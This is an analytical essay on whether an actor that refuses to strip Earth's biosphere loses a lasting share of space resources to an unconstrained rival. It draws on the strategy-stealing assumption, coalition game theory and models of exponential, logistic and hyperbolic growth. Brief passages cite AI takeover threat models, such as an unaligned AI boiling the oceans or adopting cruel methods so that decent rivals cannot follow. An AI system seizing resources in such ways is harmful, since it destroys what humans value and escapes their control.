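# Whether early limits on using Earth's resources cause a lasting loss of influence

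## The question and its background

Nearly all the energy and material that a technological civilization could ever use lies outside Earth, and writers on the long-term future have asked who will control it. An actor that limits what it takes from Earth, for example to preserve the biosphere, will probably grow more slowly than a rival that accepts no limit. If both later expand into space, the slower start may permanently reduce the first actor's share of space, or it may stop mattering once both have left Earth.

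The question concerns two equally strong actors, which could be states, alliances or companies. Each directs advanced AI systems that can design machines, run factories and build more factories with little human labour. The unconstrained actor, A, uses any land, water and air that is useful to its industry. The constrained actor, B, will not strip Earth's land, oceans and atmosphere for industry. They are otherwise alike, including in technology, competence and desire to expand. The damage at issue could be severe. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives boiled oceans and a destroyed biosphere as examples of what an AI might cause even while keeping humans alive in a shelter. Each actor's share of influence is the fraction of all usable resources that it ends up directing, and in the long run those resources are the ones in space. If both actors grew at the same rate,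 each would expect half.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes actors competing first for Earth's resources, mainly through control of the most capable AI or of self-replicating machines. They then compete for the Sun's energy, which an actor could collect with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, and finally for other stars. The post gives a rough guess, not based on a model, that about 70% of what determines the long-term future falls in the competition on Earth, about 30% in the competition for the Sun, and almost nothing later. The post is about the risk that a single actor might seize control of everything, which goes well beyond B's concern about its share. Still, B's limit constrains it during the first stage, when nearly all industry is on Earth and grows from Earth's resources, so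 much depends on how much of B's lag carries over into the solar system.

The energy available in the solar system far exceeds what is available on Earth. Earth has a radius of 6,371 km and is about 150 million km from the Sun, so it receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Humanity uses roughly 1.8 × 10¹³ watts today. Its power use could grow nearly ten thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth, and then another two billionfold before it matched the Sun's total output. The galaxy has more than a hundred billion other stars.

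B therefore gives up a trivial amount of resources. Redwood Research estimates that preserving Earth would take probably less than a billionth of all resources "by default". B's main risk is that A's head start may let it reach the Sun's energy and other stars sooner, or with more resources.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Discussions of such questions usually start from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), an essay on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Christiano imagined a world in which unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that humans do not share, controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. One would then hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources go to things humans like. That hope is reasonable if humans can do as well as the AI with the same amount of resources. Christiano's assumption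 is that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a corresponding strategy that wins about as much flexible influence.

The name comes from game theory, where "stealing" a strategy only means playing one that the opponent could have played. Christiano finds the assumption plausible because most ways of gathering resources do not depend on what the resources are for. An AI that serves humans can trade, build and invest just as an unaligned one would, and use the proceeds for human goals.

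Influence has to be flexible because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that only wants to make paperclips, the field's standard example of a pointless goal, can commit resources to that goal as soon as it acquires them. Humans can't copy this plan exactly, because they need control of resources whose use they can decide later. The assumption is that a good plan for making paperclips can be adapted, with little loss, into a good plan for keeping options open. *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) describes a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer, where the two behave identically until each decides what to build.

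To get from equal ability to equal shares, Christiano relied on a theorem from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. She modelled competition as a game in which n players each pick an action. Each player's share of the prize depends on everyone's actions and on an unknown fact x about the environment. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1, hence "unit-sum". The game is symmetric, so if players swap actions, their shares swap too. Players form coalitions, and a coalition's policy is a probability distribution over its members' actions. Taylor proved that if a coalition contains at least a fraction (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, and knows everyone else's policies, it has a policy that secures an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever x is.

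The proof treats everyone outside the large coalition as one small coalition. The large coalition divides itself into k − 1 groups, each the size of the small one, and lets any leftover players act as they like. Each group draws its actions independently from the same distribution as the small coalition. There are then k groups of equal size playing the same policy, so by symmetry they all expect the same share, and the small coalition can expect at most 1/k. Christiano's example is the case k = 100, where 99 groups of humans are each equal to the AI, so the AI can expect at most 1%.

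Two equally strong actors are the case k = 2, in which each has a policy worth at least half the value. An actor with less than half the resources has no guaranteed share. Taylor showed this with a symmetric game in which the players who choose the most popular action divide the whole prize, so a majority acting in unison on a randomly chosen action takes almost everything. If a few years of slower growth left B with, say, 41% of the two actors' combined resources, her theorem would not guarantee B any minimum eventual share. It would not guarantee A the remaining 59% either. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition with very nearly two-thirds of the players can get no more than half the value.

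Taylor herself raised a further difficulty: copying requires knowing what the other side does. In the real world, the right action depends on circumstances such as location, so an agent must copy a method for turning its own circumstances into a plan. She did not find it obvious how to infer that method from another agent's behaviour. B has a different problem, because it can see what A does on Earth but will not do the same.

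### Scruples about the means

Christiano conceded that no clean argument supports his assumption. He proposed it as a default against which to look for failures, and he listed eleven. He thought the most important was that people may be able to build smart AI but not aligned AI. This failure does not distinguish A from B, because they direct equally capable and equally obedient systems. Some of the other failures do not arise between them either. In a comment on the essay, Lukas Finnveden grouped together the failures that arise because humans want things besides flexible long-term influence. They want to stay alive and to stay in touch with the world without losing their minds, and they have many other preferences. B's wish to keep the biosphere is one of those other preferences.

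Christiano dealt with such "other preferences" in the last item on his list. An actor may care less about the far future than its rivals do, and invest less in it. He held that this may give the more future-minded side a one-time advantage, but that the contest then continues as before. For example, suppose two actors start with 100 units each. One invests all of them, and the other invests 50 and consumes the rest. If both investments then grow at the same rate, the second actor's share of the total falls from half to a third and stays there.

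A scruple about how one acquires resources may do more harm. An agent without the scruple can use a strategy that a scrupulous rival cannot copy without giving up something the rival values for its own sake. The first agent could therefore pull ahead, as Christiano allowed, unless a majority restrains it.

B's limit is a scruple about means, but an unusual one because it concerns a single planet. B has no objection to doing exactly what A does on Mercury or among the asteroids. Wei Dai, a persistent critic in the comments on Christiano's essay, gave a different example for the same item. He suggested that the best way to gain resources might involve large numbers of suffering digital minds, or that an unaligned AI might adopt such methods on purpose so that decent competitors could not follow. Christiano replied that it was not clear to him whether the latter was possible. A refusal to create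 suffering minds would apply at every star an actor reaches, whereas most of B's limit stops applying once its industry leaves Earth. We therefore cannot tell from Christiano's list alone whether B's handicap resembles the spender's single loss or a drag that never ends.

People who work on alignment often speak of an "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to get an AI to aim at the right thing. Carlsmith distinguishes this from a disadvantage that comes from the content of the values themselves and would remain even if engineers had completely solved alignment. His examples include a refusal to lie, cheat and steal, an unwillingness to win through tyranny or exploitation, and the need to protect frail biological humans. B has this second kind of disadvantage, because its AI does what B asks and B asks it to leave the oceans alone. Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption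 "may well be false in important ways". However, he worries most about an agent that burns resources merely to grow faster, and A need not be one, since A, like B, wants resources for some further purpose.

### How much a one-time loss can cost

A loss that happens only once may still be large. Dai called Christiano's treatment of this point "too glib". Perhaps long-term preferences are in some sense the right ones, so that people who reflected carefully would wish they had given the far future more weight. In that case, people who start out caring too little about the far future give an advantage to AI systems that care about it more, and humanity could lose much of the potential value of the universe through that single advantage. Dai was also not sure that the advantage would come only once, and noted elsewhere in the thread that the claim may fail if human values are inconsistent over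 time. For example, someone who decides every year that this year is the exception would lose influence every year.

Christiano did not defend the size of the loss in his reply. He wrote that he also worried about people who fail to understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new opportunities to spoil it. He was particularly concerned that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time, which is worse than opting out of the competition. He granted that his essay probably should have included this failure.

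Dai's objection therefore still stands. A one-time loss can still be large, and it is permanent if everyone grows at the same rate afterwards. If B's expected share fell from half to 41%, B would direct about a sixth less of the universe than it otherwise would have, forever. Whether a living Earth is worth that loss is a question of values, but whether B has to accept the loss at all depends on growth and competition.

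### The possible answers

Let the size ratio r be B's productive resources divided by A's at a given moment. If the two actors divide everything between them in proportion to their size, B's share is r/(1 + r). At the outset r = 1 and the share is one half. By the end of the Earth-bound phase r has fallen to some value r₀ below 1. After that there are three possibilities:

1. The gap closes. The ratio climbs back towards 1 and B's share towards one half.

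2. The gap stays at a fixed ratio. B's share remains r₀/(1 + r₀) however large both actors become.

3. The gap widens. The ratio keeps falling and B's share falls with it, in the extreme case to nothing.

"Gap" here means the ratio between two actors' sizes, not the difference. If A has 10 units and B has 7, and both grow tenfold, the difference rises from 3 units to 30, but B still has 41% of the total. The delay, which is how much later B reaches A's current size, is a separate measure, because the ratio it implies depends on the growth rate. An actor one year behind is half its rival's size if both double yearly, but less than 1% smaller if both double once a century. The answer can also change over time. A gap might hold steady on Earth, widen as the actors compete for the Sun's energy, and close again at other stars, or the two actors might settle their shares by treaty before this process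 ends.

Whether B spares Earth permanently is a separate question from whether it loses share permanently. If the gap between A and B closes, B could protect the biosphere for a billion years and still end up with almost half of all resources, because Earth's are a tiny fraction of the total. But if the ratio stays fixed, B could drop its limit after five years and still trail forever, because nothing it does to Earth afterwards would remove the lead A gained in those years.

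Published estimates of how long the limit would delay B are few and rough. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that keeping Earth livable enough for human survival would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year", but stressed that the figure depends heavily on how fast AI develops. B wants a living biosphere, which is much more than bare human survival, so its delay could be longer. The difference between a month and a year could matter. One commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thought that a one-year gap in starting self-replicating industry would decide the contest, and therefore expected no faction with the technology to wait that long. The post's author disagreed about how secure the leader on Earth would be, since a weaker power that turned to the Sun's energy first, or invested far more in it, might still overtake the leader.

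## How a limit on using Earth becomes a smaller size or a later start

How much B loses depends first on how the limit affects its industry. The limit could slow B's growth, lower the maximum it can reach, or reduce its industry once by a fixed amount. People might call any of these a 10% handicap, but they lead to very different losses.

### What a limit does to B's industry

Suppose B refuses to burn coal or mine under rainforests, and surveys every site for rare species before it builds. B's factories and power plants then cost more or take longer to finish, so its industry grows more slowly for as long as it depends on Earth. This loss compounds because B uses its factories to help build new ones, so a delay in finishing one also delays the next.

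A ceiling has no effect on B until B reaches it. Suppose B builds as fast as A but will use at most 70% as much land or energy as A would. If both double yearly, B stops about six months before A does, and the whole gap between them opens in those six months. If B's ceiling is lower than A's by a fraction f, B's size ratio is at most 1 − f once A has reached its ceiling. With f = 0.3, the ratio is 0.7 and B's share is 41%. But if both actors move into space before B reaches its ceiling, B loses nothing.

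B might also suffer a one-time loss, for example by dismantling its factories in a river delta and rebuilding them in a desert. If B loses a tenth of its industry this way, the ratio falls to 0.9 and B's share to 47%. Both figures stay there if the two actors grow at the same rate afterwards.

Real rules would probably mix these effects. A ban on building in forests would barely slow B while it still had plenty of desert to build on. It would slow B more as good sites ran out, and eventually it would cap how much B could build.

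So far B has accepted its limit alone. A rule that slows both actors by the same proportion delays them equally and leaves the ratio unchanged. Tom Davidson describes a loss of this kind in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He imagines a country with more than half of world output that suddenly stops trading, after which every country's output falls to a third. The country still has more than half of what remains. If economies were doubling yearly, everyone would have lost about 19 months of growth and nobody would have lost any share. (A common rule can still favour one side, of course. A ban on coal costs more to whoever has the coal.)

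B has another reason to prefer a rule that also binds A. Air and heat spread around the whole planet, so if A boils the oceans, B's forests die too. If B limits only itself, it protects at most the parts of nature that it can shield from A's industry, and it might bear the full loss of growth without keeping a living Earth.

### The size ratio and the delay

Write g for A's growth rate, d for the amount by which B's growth rate falls short of it, and T for the number of years that the shortfall lasts. In that time A grows by a factor of e^(gT) and B by a factor of e^((g − d)T). Dividing the second factor by the first gives the change in the size ratio:

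r after T years = r at the start × e^(−dT)

When the limit stops slowing B, its growth rate returns to g. To reach the size that A had at the end of the T years, B must still grow by a factor of e^(dT), which takes

delay = dT/g

If the limit went on slowing B, catching up to that size would take slightly longer, dT/(g − d).

For example, suppose A and B start with one unit of industry each. A doubles every year, and B grows 10% more slowly for five years, then at A's rate. A's growth rate is ln 2, or 0.693 a year, and B's is 0.624 for the first five years, so d is 0.069. After five years A has doubled five times and has 32 units, while B has doubled four and a half times and has 22.6. The ratio of B to A is e^(−0.347), or 0.71, so B's share of the total is 0.71/1.71, or 41%. The delay is 0.347/0.693, or half a year. B reaches 32 units after five and a half years, when A has 45.

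Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gives a similar example in *The AI industrial explosion* (2026). Two countries start at the same size, and each could grow at a rate of 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything it produces and the other reinvests half. Binder writes that the first will have twice the production of the second after two years. The formula gives about the same result, since a growth shortfall of 0.40 a year for two years leaves the second country with e^(−0.8), or 0.45, of the first's production. The result is the same whether the slower country consumes the other half or forgoes it to protect a forest.

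### How large the shortfall might be

The 10% in the example is an assumption. There seems to be no published estimate of how much a limit like B's would slow an automated economy, but Binder's model gives some idea. He took US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, added how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, and replaced all workers with robots and computers. He then calculated the fastest rate at which such an economy could reproduce itself. With today's manufacturing methods and no consumption, it would double in nine months to 1.2 years. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that these analyses show that such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, but estimates of a limit's proportional effect may be more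 reliable than estimates of the growth rate itself.

Avoiding certain mines would slow B's growth only slightly. Binder estimated that as the best ores run out, mining most metals would take 1.5 to 3 times as much equipment, and that this would lower a growth rate of 0.788 by about 0.02, or 2.5%. If refusing to mine in protected places increased the equipment B needed by the same amount, B would still have 48% of the two actors' industry after A's industry had doubled five times.

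Giving up fossil fuels would be a greater disadvantage. In Binder's model, an economy that runs entirely on solar or nuclear electricity grows "materially slower" than one that burns fossil fuels, though the difference shrinks as the alternatives become cheaper. A could not rely on cheap oil for long, because building a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the world's reserves. Coal is plentiful, but burning it on that scale would have a catastrophic effect on the climate, which A may be willing to accept.

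Waiting could slow growth more than any other restriction. When an economy doubles in under a year, materials that sit in an unfinished building could have produced a great deal elsewhere. Binder found that buildings and other structures make up about half of the capital in a fast-growing economy. As an example, assume that growth would be 0.79 a year if structures were useful immediately and never wore out. Growth falls to about 0.66 if materials for structures wait six months before they become useful, and to about 0.57 if they wait a year. This is rough arithmetic based loosely on Binder's model and not one of his results, but it suggests that environmental surveys could slow B's growth by 14% if they lengthened its wait from six months to a year. A 10% shortfall is therefore plausible, though B could reduce it by surveying sites well before it needs them.

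### Why doublings matter more than years

If we express the shortfall as a fraction of the growth rate, the growth rate drops out of the calculation. Let s be d/g, and let n be the number of times A doubles while the limit slows B. The size ratio is multiplied by 2^(−sn), and the delay is sn of A's doubling times. With s = 0.1 and n = 5, B ends up at 0.71 of A's size whether the five doublings take five years or five months, but the delay is six months in the first case and about two weeks in the second.

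Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) uses a rough initial doubling time of one year for robots, but suggests that with much better technology it could fall below a month, to weeks or even days, since rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days.

A long period of slow growth can contain as many doublings as a short period of fast growth. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* projects that humanity's power use, now about 20 terawatts, will grow tenfold each century at the present rate and exceed all the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 400 years. The physicist Tom Murphy used the same growth rate, 2.3% a year, in a calculation that Vinding describes in *The future of growth*. Growing from 20 terawatts to all of Earth's sunlight takes about 13 doublings. An actor that grew 10% more slowly than its rival throughout would end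 up at 0.41 of the rival's size, whether the rival grew 2.3% a year for four centuries or doubled every year for 13 years. The actor would be about 39 years behind in the slow case and 16 months behind in the fast one.

The introduction to 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes a more extreme case, in which a country that delays joining an economic explosion risks facing rivals 10, 100 and then 1,000 times its size. If the country and a rival started at the same size and the country did not grow, the rival would be ten times its size after 3.3 doublings and a thousand times its size after ten. B is much better off than that country because it grows throughout.

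### How many doublings fit on Earth

Using all of Earth's sunlight would leave no biosphere. Forethought's estimate of how many robots Earth could support assumes that they run on 5% of that sunlight, about 10¹⁶ watts. Shulman considers harvesting 5% or 10%. Reaching 5% from 20 terawatts would take about nine doublings.

Waste heat could stop B much sooner. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Nuclear fission, fusion and fossil fuels add heat to the Earth, as do dark solar panels on pale deserts, but using sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway does not. Climate scientists usually estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. At that rate, about 6.6 × 10¹⁴ watts of added heat over the whole Earth would cause 1 °C of warming, and that is only five doublings away. The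 table shows how B would fare if a 10% shortfall lasted from today until each of these points.

| Where growth on Earth stops | Power use in watts | Doublings from today | B's size ratio | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C of warming from new heat | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ | 5 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 1 × 10¹⁶ | 9 | 0.54 | 35% |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 13 | 0.41 | 29% |

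These counts assume that industry grows in step with its energy use. If machines become more efficient, industry can double more often within the same energy budget, and B falls further behind. The counts also depend on the starting point. Forethought counted fewer than 100,000 existing humanoid robots and room for about 10¹⁴, a difference of 30 doublings. If B completed 10% fewer doublings than A over that whole range, it would have an eighth as many robots. But B's limit would hardly slow the early doublings, when both actors can convert car factories and need little new land. Energy use is therefore a better guide than robot numbers to when the limit matters.

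In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidson guessed that Earth has room for enough orders of magnitude of growth for one actor to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, without going to space. He acknowledged that this might be wrong, and it depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets larger, so that a lead widens by itself. With steady doubling, even 13 doublings at a 10% shortfall leave A only about two and a half times as large as B.

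That might be enough if a modest lead in size brings a large lead in weapons. The summary of another podcast episode, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, suggests that twice a rival's GDP could bring a 30-year technological lead and military dominance. A would have twice B's industry after ten doublings. But A and B have the same technology by assumption, and B would lose its half of the universe this way only if it could neither copy A's inventions nor deter an attack.

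### When industry leaves Earth early

Both actors have reasons to expand into space before they fill the Earth. Shulman thinks Earth's ability to shed heat is the hardest physical limit to engineer around, and that it will eventually push industry into space, where solar energy and minerals are more abundant. Computer chips can go early because they can work in orbit and send back only their results. B feels this pressure sooner than A, because once B has used up the sites it allows itself on Earth, a factory on the Moon looks attractive, while A still has cheap land to build on.

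Energy for launches need not delay the two actors for long. Lifting a million tonnes of equipment out of Earth's gravity takes at least 6 × 10¹⁶ joules, which humanity uses in less than an hour. Even if launchers wasted 99% of their energy, they would need less than four days of humanity's energy use. It is harder to develop machines that can mine, refine and build in space without constant supplies from Earth. If those machines exist after only two doublings, a 10% shortfall leaves B with 47% of the two actors' industry when both begin to leave. If the machines take another ten doublings to develop, B's share could fall much further.

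### A smaller start or a later one

With the same lag, B could start expanding into space on the same day as A with less industry, or start later with as much industry as A had when it left. In the five-year example, B has 22.6 units to A's 32 on the day A leaves, and it reaches 32 units half a year later. As long as both keep doubling yearly, the two options are equivalent, because an actor half a year behind is always 0.71 times its rival's size.

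A smaller size and a later start are no longer equivalent when each side's share depends on something other than steady growth. If an asteroid belongs to whoever lands on it first, a smaller fleet that leaves on the same day can still reach some asteroids first. An equal fleet that leaves six months later may find the best ones taken. If nobody can claim a place just by arriving first, and A's growth slows as it runs out of material, B's later start matters less over time.

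Whether B starts smaller or later depends on what A and B were waiting for. If they were waiting for a technology, such as a factory that can build copies of itself from lunar rock, they can leave at the same time, but B has less industry. If they were waiting until they had enough industry to launch at all, B leaves later. For example, if launching takes 10 units of industry, A reaches that after 3.3 years and B after 3.7, so B leaves four and a half months later.

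B can also match A's launch by using a larger share of its smaller economy. If the expedition requires 10 units of industry and both actors have the technology in year five, A must use 31% of its industry and B 44%. An expedition that required much of B's industry would strain it, but one that required little would let B match A's launch almost regardless of the gap on Earth. This is perhaps the best reason to think a slow start on Earth need not matter much. But Davidson points out that if countries take space resources in proportion to their GDP, a temporary economic lead becomes a permanent one. B's share relative to A's would then stay at whatever their GDP ratio was when the resources were divided, and sending an equal first expedition would help B only if later shipments from Earth did not far exceed it.

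### Where the limit stops applying

B's growth rate recovers as its industry leaves Earth. B may still run its launch sites more gently, and it has to leave enough sunlight for Earth, but these limits affect a shrinking part of its economy.

A principle against disturbing any untouched place would reduce B's share far more than a limit that applied only on Earth. The Sun's whole output is another 31 doublings beyond the sunlight that reaches Earth. If B grew 10% more slowly through all 44 doublings from today's power use, its size ratio would fall to about 0.05 and its share to less than 5%. Its share would be 29% if the shortfall ended when B had used all of Earth's sunlight. Carlsmith fears that some values, including beauty, may be uncompetitive, and a love of wilderness everywhere would be another. A rule that protects living things would reduce B's share much less, since it would limit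 B on Earth and perhaps in a few places such as Mars, if microbes live there, but not on bare rock.

B could also treat the wider principle as a ceiling and leave part of each resource alone, such as half of every asteroid belt. It would then build at full speed on the rest and end up with half the industry that A could build from the same territory. As long as B controlled the untouched half, it could still decide later what to do with it and would have lost no flexible influence. But B would have to stop A from mining it.

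## Whether a gap in size widens, holds or closes

After five years of slower growth, B has 22.6 units of industry to A's 32, a ratio of 0.71. Suppose B's limit then stops slowing its growth. A and B again have the same technology and opportunities, but B is smaller. B's share from then on depends on whether a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one, more slowly, or at the same rate.

The table shows B's share under four models of growth, and under a fifth in which something keeps slowing B. Nobody seems to have published such a calculation for an actor like B, so the figures come from applying standard growth equations to the example.

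| How A and B grow from then on | B's size ratio | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, at the same rate | stays at 0.71 | 41% |
| Towards one ceiling that they share | stays at 0.71 | 41% |
| Towards separate ceilings of equal height | rises towards 1 | approaches 50% |
| Hyperbolically, so that growth speeds up with size | 0.19 once A has grown tenfold, 0.02 once A has grown a hundredfold | 16%, then 2% |
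| Exponentially, with B still 10% slower for 30 doublings of A | 0.09 | 8% |

### Equal growth and a shared pool

If both actors grow exponentially at rate g, then t years after the limit stops slowing B their sizes are

A(t) = 32e^(gt) and B(t) = 22.6e^(gt)

The factor e^(gt) cancels when we divide one by the other, so B's share stays at 41%.

No economy can double forever on finite resources. A common way to represent this is logistic growth, which starts out exponential and slows as resources run out. Let K be the most industry that some common pool, such as the material of the asteroid belt, can support. If A and B draw on the same pool, then

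dA/dt = gA(1 − (A + B)/K)

dB/dt = gB(1 − (A + B)/K)

The expression in brackets is the fraction of the pool that is still free. It is the same for both actors, so scarcity slows them equally and the ratio stays at 0.71. If the pool supports 1,000 units, A ends up with 586 and B with 414.

The delay is a misleading measure here. B reaches 32 units about half a year after A did, but it never reaches 586, because nothing in the pool is free by then.

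This result requires that both actors can reach the remaining resources equally easily, and that neither has deposits of its own.

### Separate ceilings

Suppose instead that each actor has its own reserve, which supports K units of industry, and neither can use the other's:

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K)

dB/dt = gB(1 − B/K)

Now A slows down first, because it fills its reserve first, and B catches up. With 500 units each and an initial doubling time of a year, the ratio of B to A rises from 0.71 to 0.83 after four years, 0.92 after six and 0.98 after eight. B always stays slightly more than half a year behind A on the same path, but the gap in size closes as A runs out of room to grow.

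The outcome depends on the size of the reserves. If A and B had divided the 1,000 units in proportion to their industry on the day B's limit stopped slowing it, their ceilings would be 586 and 414 units, and B would end up with 41% of the total. The outcome also depends on A respecting the boundary between the reserves. After four years, A has filled more than half of its reserve and B only 43% of its own, so A would gain a lot by moving into the part B has not used.

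The limit on each actor could also come from technology. In his Forethought essay, Davidson expects that a country far ahead in technology would eventually run out of things to invent and stop growing, and that the others would then catch up. He makes an exception for a country that has used its lead to take resources in space.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Under hyperbolic growth, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy ten times larger grows ten times as fast. An economy that starts at size Y₀ follows

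Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where k is a constant. The formula gives infinite output at t = 1/(kY₀), which people call a singularity. No real economy can get there, so growth must slow down at some earlier point. Until then, the formula punishes a late start very heavily.

For example, suppose that when B's limit stops slowing B, A is growing at 0.69 a year, a rate that would double its size every year, and that growth then becomes hyperbolic. A's singularity is 17 months away. B starts at 0.71 times A's size, so its singularity is about two years away. When 90% of the time to A's singularity has passed, A has grown tenfold and B has not quite tripled, which leaves B with 16% of the total. At 99% of the time, A has grown a hundredfold and B by a factor of 3.3, which leaves B with about 2%.

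B still reaches each size only about seven months after A, and this delay does not change. B loses nearly everything because of this delay, since A does most of its growing near the end. A goes from ten times to a hundred times its starting size in under seven weeks.

How much B loses depends on how far A grows before hyperbolic growth ends. If A grows by a factor of F in that time, a size ratio of r becomes

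r/(r + F(1 − r))

If A only doubles, the ratio falls from 0.71 to 0.55 and B's share falls to 35%. If both then grow exponentially at the same rate, B keeps that share.

The outcome also depends on how steeply the growth rate rises with size. Suppose an economy ten times larger grew only 26% faster. Growth would still be faster than exponential, but B's share would fall only from 41% to 37% while A grew a hundredfold. Evidence that growth will accelerate is therefore not enough to conclude that B will lose almost all of its share.

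### A shortfall that continues

In the last row of the table, growth does not depend on size, and B keeps growing 10% more slowly than A, even in space. Over 30 doublings of A, roughly the increase from using all the sunlight that reaches Earth to using the Sun's whole output, the ratio of B's size to A's falls from 0.71 to about 0.09, and B's share falls to 8%.

Even a small shortfall in B's growth rate matters if it lasts. If B grew just 1% more slowly over those 30 doublings, its share would fall to 36%. This could happen if B consumed slightly more of its output than A, or refused to use some technology anywhere. But B can end such a shortfall by changing its behaviour, whereas under hyperbolic growth it would fall further behind even if it did exactly what A does.

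### Why a larger economy might grow faster

The main published case for a widening gap is Davidson's Superexponential Growth Argument, from the same Forethought essay. Today, a country can turn its output into more machines, but it cannot simply buy more workers. Once AI systems and robots can do all the work, a country can also use its output to add labour, which produces more output. Davidson expects this loop, along with economies' existing feedback loops, to make growth faster and faster. If every country followed the hyperbolic formula, the largest economy would eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output.

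Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly. He says one country could pull that far ahead only if growth became very fast, with output doubling every couple of years, but he finds such growth plausible.

However, being able to buy labour does not by itself favour the larger economy. If technology stays the same, twice as many robots in twice as many factories produce twice as much, and a large economy doubles no faster than a small one. A larger economy pulls ahead only if it improves its technology faster, for example because it has more AI researchers, or if it gets more from each machine by operating at a larger scale. B's prospects therefore depend on whether it can share in A's improvements. Most of the objections Davidson considers bear on this.

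### Trade

The first objection is that countries trade, so a country's growth depends on the size of its whole trading bloc, not just its own size. The US produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with everyone else, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. So a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks this is achievable. He estimates, by analogy with Britain's rise during the industrial revolution, that a lead in AI could raise the US share to about 70%. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

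For B, free trade with A would be a strong protection. If the two economies were fully integrated, the growth rate of each would depend on their combined size:

growth rate of A = growth rate of B = k(A + B)

A and B grow at the same rate, so the ratio stays at 0.71 even though growth is hyperbolic. But in this model A could widen the gap by ending trade, which would immediately cut its own growth rate by 41% and B's by 59%. A would have to accept slower growth for a while to gain a larger share later.

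In a world with only two actors, A already has the majority it needs, because B's years of restraint have left A with 59% of all industry. If there are third parties, B could form a trading bloc with some of them. B is 9.4 units smaller than A, so the bloc would be larger than A if B's partners had more than 9.4 units combined, about 15% of the world's industry. Having trading partners might then matter more to B than being slightly behind.

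A second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. The supply chain for computer chips, for example, passes through many countries, and a country that left it would have to rediscover how to make the machines that print chips. Davidson does not think this would stop a determined leading country. It could withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate a trade deal that preserves its lead. If its economy doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover the output it lost by withdrawing.

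B's limit might make it more dependent on trade than A. If B will not open a copper mine under a rainforest, it can buy copper from A, and if A sells at a reasonable price, B may recover much of the growth it gave up. But an embargo would then hurt B more than A. And if B's ethical aim is for the rainforest to survive, not just to avoid cutting it down itself, it gains nothing by paying A to mine there. B would do better to buy copper from a desert or from a site A has already ruined.

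### Copying

Davidson considers the most serious objection to be technological diffusion, the spread of inventions from those who make them to everyone else. The leader has to discover each new technology, while countries behind it can copy. Copying allowed Japan and later China to grow much faster than the US in the 20th century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on training techniques that US companies had developed. Davidson thinks that a single graph, published when OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Anyone who buys a robot or a chip can also take it apart to learn how it works.

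Stopping this would require a government to block profitable sales by its own companies. It would also have to give up much of the value of its AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in a German factory how to build better robots. The new robots would be in Germany, and so would any robots they built. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion.

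B has less reason to be reassured by this than most countries do today. Davidson doubts the US would make such an effort, partly because its companies compete with each other and partly because many Americans would object. But A is, by assumption, a single coordinated actor. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might make the effort, and A could resemble such a group.

Copying would also do less for B than it did for postwar Japan. Japan's technology was far behind that of the US, so it could grow quickly by adopting what already existed. B starts with the same technology as A and lacks only machines, so it has no backlog of inventions that would let it grow faster than A. If B copies everything A invents from then on, the two will grow at the same rate and the ratio will stay at 0.71. While still on Earth, B would also have little use for some of A's inventions, such as a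 cheaper way to strip the seabed.

The last objection Davidson considers is about precedent. In a group of 100 people with equal economies, 51 could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to start. Davidson gives this objection little weight, because a shared ideology could hold the group together, and a single country could stop its regions from breaking away. A is a single actor, so this worry would not restrain it. But it might help B find allies, because any third party that helped A outgrow B could be outgrown next.

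### RAND's model of lasting leads

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) examined the same disagreement with a more detailed model. In this model, a leader and a follower differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it on. Sytsma measured each gap as the logarithm of the ratio between the two. The leader has a "decisive economic advantage" when these gaps widen one another, so that its early lead grows by itself and the follower cannot catch up in time to matter.

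The central part of the model is simple when there is enough hardware and the leader's head start has ended. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use. In slightly different notation from Sytsma's,

dx/dt = βz − ux

dz/dt = ρx − vz

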